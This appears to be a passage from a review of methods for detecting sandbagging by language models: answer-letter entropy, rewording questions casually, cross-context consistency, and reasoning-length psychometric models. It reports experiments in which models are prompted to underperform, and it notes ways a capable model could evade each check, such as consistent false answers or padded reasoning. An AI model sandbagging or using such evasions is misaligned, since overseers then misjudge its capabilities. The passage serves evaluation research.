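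The result for individual questions was less clear. Before collecting the data, Cacioli decided that a strong position preference should produce the same letter on more than half the questions after the options were rotated. Llama gave the same letter on only 37%, and on another 20% it chose the same option in its new position. If it had drawn letters at random with the same position preferences and ignored the content, these figures would have been about 31% and 8%. Llama therefore seems to have combined a preference for certain positions with some sensitivity to the options' content.

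A third experiment supports this interpretation. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, gave Llama-3-8B and the newer Llama-3.1-8B six different instructions to perform badly. When told to sandbag, both models concentrated their answers on a few letters but were still more likely to get an item right if they had answered it correctly under honest instructions. When given the most elaborate instruction, which was to identify the most likely correct answer and then choose another, Llama-3-8B chose option I on 99.9% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B chose it on 87%. That instruction may have been too complicated for them to follow, since both models chose I every time when the prompt specified only the answer format and contained no question.

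An evaluator can detect a model's preference for certain answer letters by calculating the normalized entropy of the letters it chooses across a whole test. Hu and colleagues used the same measure for repeated answers. In the rotation study, Llama's entropy was 0.97 when it was honest, close to the maximum of 1, and 0.68 when it was sandbagging. This check needs only the chosen letters, not the answer key or other models' results.

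This check would not catch every case. In the third experiment, one vague instruction reduced accuracy by about 8 percentage points while entropy stayed above 0.9, the threshold below which Cacioli considered answers suspiciously concentrated on certain letters. Honest models can also favour certain letters. Phi chose J on 19% of questions before any instruction to underperform. Cacioli cautions that the false-alarm rate is unknown for other unusual prompts and that a more sophisticated model could avoid correct answers without favouring any letter.

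These studies used small models that received explicit instructions and had to answer immediately with a letter. Larger models may behave differently, especially if they can reason first. The position preference should also affect person-fit, since a model that favours E will miss easy items that have a different answer and get some hard items right because the answer is E. None of the three studies tested this.

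### Changing the wording of a question

A sandbagging model underperforms selectively, so an evaluator can ask the same question in a context less likely to trigger the underperformance. For example, the evaluator can write each question twice, once in formal, exam-like language and once in the casual style of an ordinary user, with informal spelling and punctuation. A model that fails only during evaluations should do better on the casual version, while one that lacks the knowledge should do about equally badly on both.

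A test of this idea used 200 open-ended questions on biosecurity, each in a formal and a casual version. The questions were adapted from a multiple-choice benchmark, with the answer options removed because they made models treat even a casual question as an evaluation. The system prompt instructed three models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to answer incorrectly if a question looked like part of a developer's safety tests. Accuracy was then at least 50% lower on the formal versions than on the casual ones. Without the instruction, accuracy was nearly the same on both, so the formal wording did not make the questions much harder.

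A further control added a statement that the casual questions were part of an evaluation. Accuracy fell sharply again, which suggests that the models had not recognised the questions as a test without the statement.

The result is a good check of the method but gives little evidence of how often it would work in practice, because the prompt told the models to respond to the same difference that the test measured. A model that sandbagged without being told to might use other clues, or might underperform on every question about biological weapons whether or not it recognised an evaluation. In either case, it could score equally low on both versions.

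An evaluator can treat the casual wording as an elicitation condition and estimate its effect, δ. As with other conditions, the evaluator needs to compare this estimate with those for honest models, because wording affects their answers too.

*Same Question, Different Lies* proposes a more general version, Cross-Context Consistency (C³), which doesn't require the evaluator to guess which wording will make a model stop sandbagging. The evaluator asks each question in several ways, uses an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, and calculates the average distance between the lists. The argument is that real ignorance produces the same confusion each time, while a model faking ignorance has to decide afresh how to appear weak, and its choices won't always match.

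The method needs no examples of sandbagging and no access to the model's activations. *Same Question, Different Lies* reports that the method gave a useful signal in prompted and fine-tuned models when other methods based only on outputs failed. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* reports that cross-context consistency caught 67% of sandbagging with a 5% false-alarm rate.

The main assumption is questionable for both honest and sandbagging models. An honest model that knows nothing about a question may invent a different answer each time and so look inconsistent. A sandbagging model could use a fixed rule, such as always giving the same false value for a particular chemical property, and would then look as consistent as a model with a real misconception. However, comparing a model with itself avoids the serious error of mistaking differences between models for signs of deception. *When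 Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* also tested probes trained to separate deceptive text from honest text. They detected 89% of sandbagging when the honest and sandbagging answers could come from different models, but only 2% in a test that controlled for the model, because they had learned to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of whether it was deceptive.

### Effort and the length of reasoning

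People also underperform because they don't try. *Disengage When Returns Diminish* (Much, Mutak and colleagues, 2026) reviews psychometric models that use response times to separate low effort from low ability. In mixture models, a test-taker either works on an item normally or responds without engaging with it, for example by guessing quickly. In race models, the test-taker gives up if a time limit arrives before they finish solving the item. Other models describe how information builds up as a person works.

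Much, Mutak and colleagues object that mixture models allow only two levels of effort, while race models set the moment of giving up independently of how much progress the person is making. In their own model, the information a person has gathered after time t is

I(t) = μ(1 − e^(−αt))

The limit μ is the most information the person can reach on this item, and α is how quickly they approach it. They solve the item if I(t) reaches a threshold, c₁. They give up if the rate of progress falls below another threshold, c₂, before that happens.

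Suppose c₁ is 10 and c₂ is 0.5. A person with μ = 10.4 and α = 0.4 would need 8.1 units of time to solve the item but gives up after 5.3. If c₂ were 0.1, the same person would continue for up to 9.3 units and solve it, so the failure at c₂ = 0.5 reflects a lack of persistence. A person with μ = 9 could never solve the item because they lack the ability. Response times across many items can help distinguish such cases.

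This approach only partly fits sandbagging. A person who doesn't try usually saves time, but a sandbagging model could work out the correct answer and then give a different one. The time a language model takes also depends on the hardware and how busy the service is, so the number of tokens it writes before answering is a better measure of how much work it did.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, add this number to item response theory. Their version predicts right and wrong answers from ability, θ, as the two-parameter model does, although with a slightly different S-shaped curve. It predicts the length of the reasoning, T, from a second trait, τ, which they call speed:

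ln T = ω − φτ + error

Here ω is the amount of reasoning an item usually requires, and φ measures how strongly the length of that reasoning depends on the model's speed. Ability and speed have correlation ρ across the group of language models, so the length of a model's reasoning also affects its ability estimate.

The researchers tested more than 80 open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four sets of competition mathematics problems. The correlation was strongly negative on all four sets and strongest on the hardest, which means more able models tended to write longer reasoning. On 100 problems from the three harder sets, the average error in predicting answers to new items was 0.183, compared with 0.269 for ordinary IRT.

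This approach could make sandbagging harder to detect. If the correlation ρ between speed and ability is −0.8, a model whose speed is one standard deviation below average has an expected ability 0.8 standard deviations above average before any answers are scored. A sandbagging model that wrote very little would therefore receive an even lower ability estimate than its wrong answers alone would give it. A model could also raise its estimate by writing more without reasoning any better. Xu and colleagues found that response length can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. One Qwen model solved 14 of the 30 problems on AIME25 and another solved 15, but the first ranked higher because it wrote more.

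An evaluator could better detect deliberate underperformance by examining each item separately. A wrong answer after unusually short reasoning could mean the model made no real attempt. A wrong answer to an easy question after long reasoning could mean it found the solution and concealed it. Both patterns also have innocent explanations. Xu and colleagues note that some models reason at length and still fail on hard problems, and that weak models sometimes give up on the hardest set after writing very little reasoning.

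Neither paper reports a test on sandbagging. Much, Mutak and colleagues designed their model for human achievement tests, and Xu and colleagues used length to improve ability estimates. Password-locked models would provide a suitable test if they wrote out their reasoning, because researchers could compare its length on the same items with and without the password. The test would also need to include models that had learned to write reasoning of normal length before giving a wrong answer.
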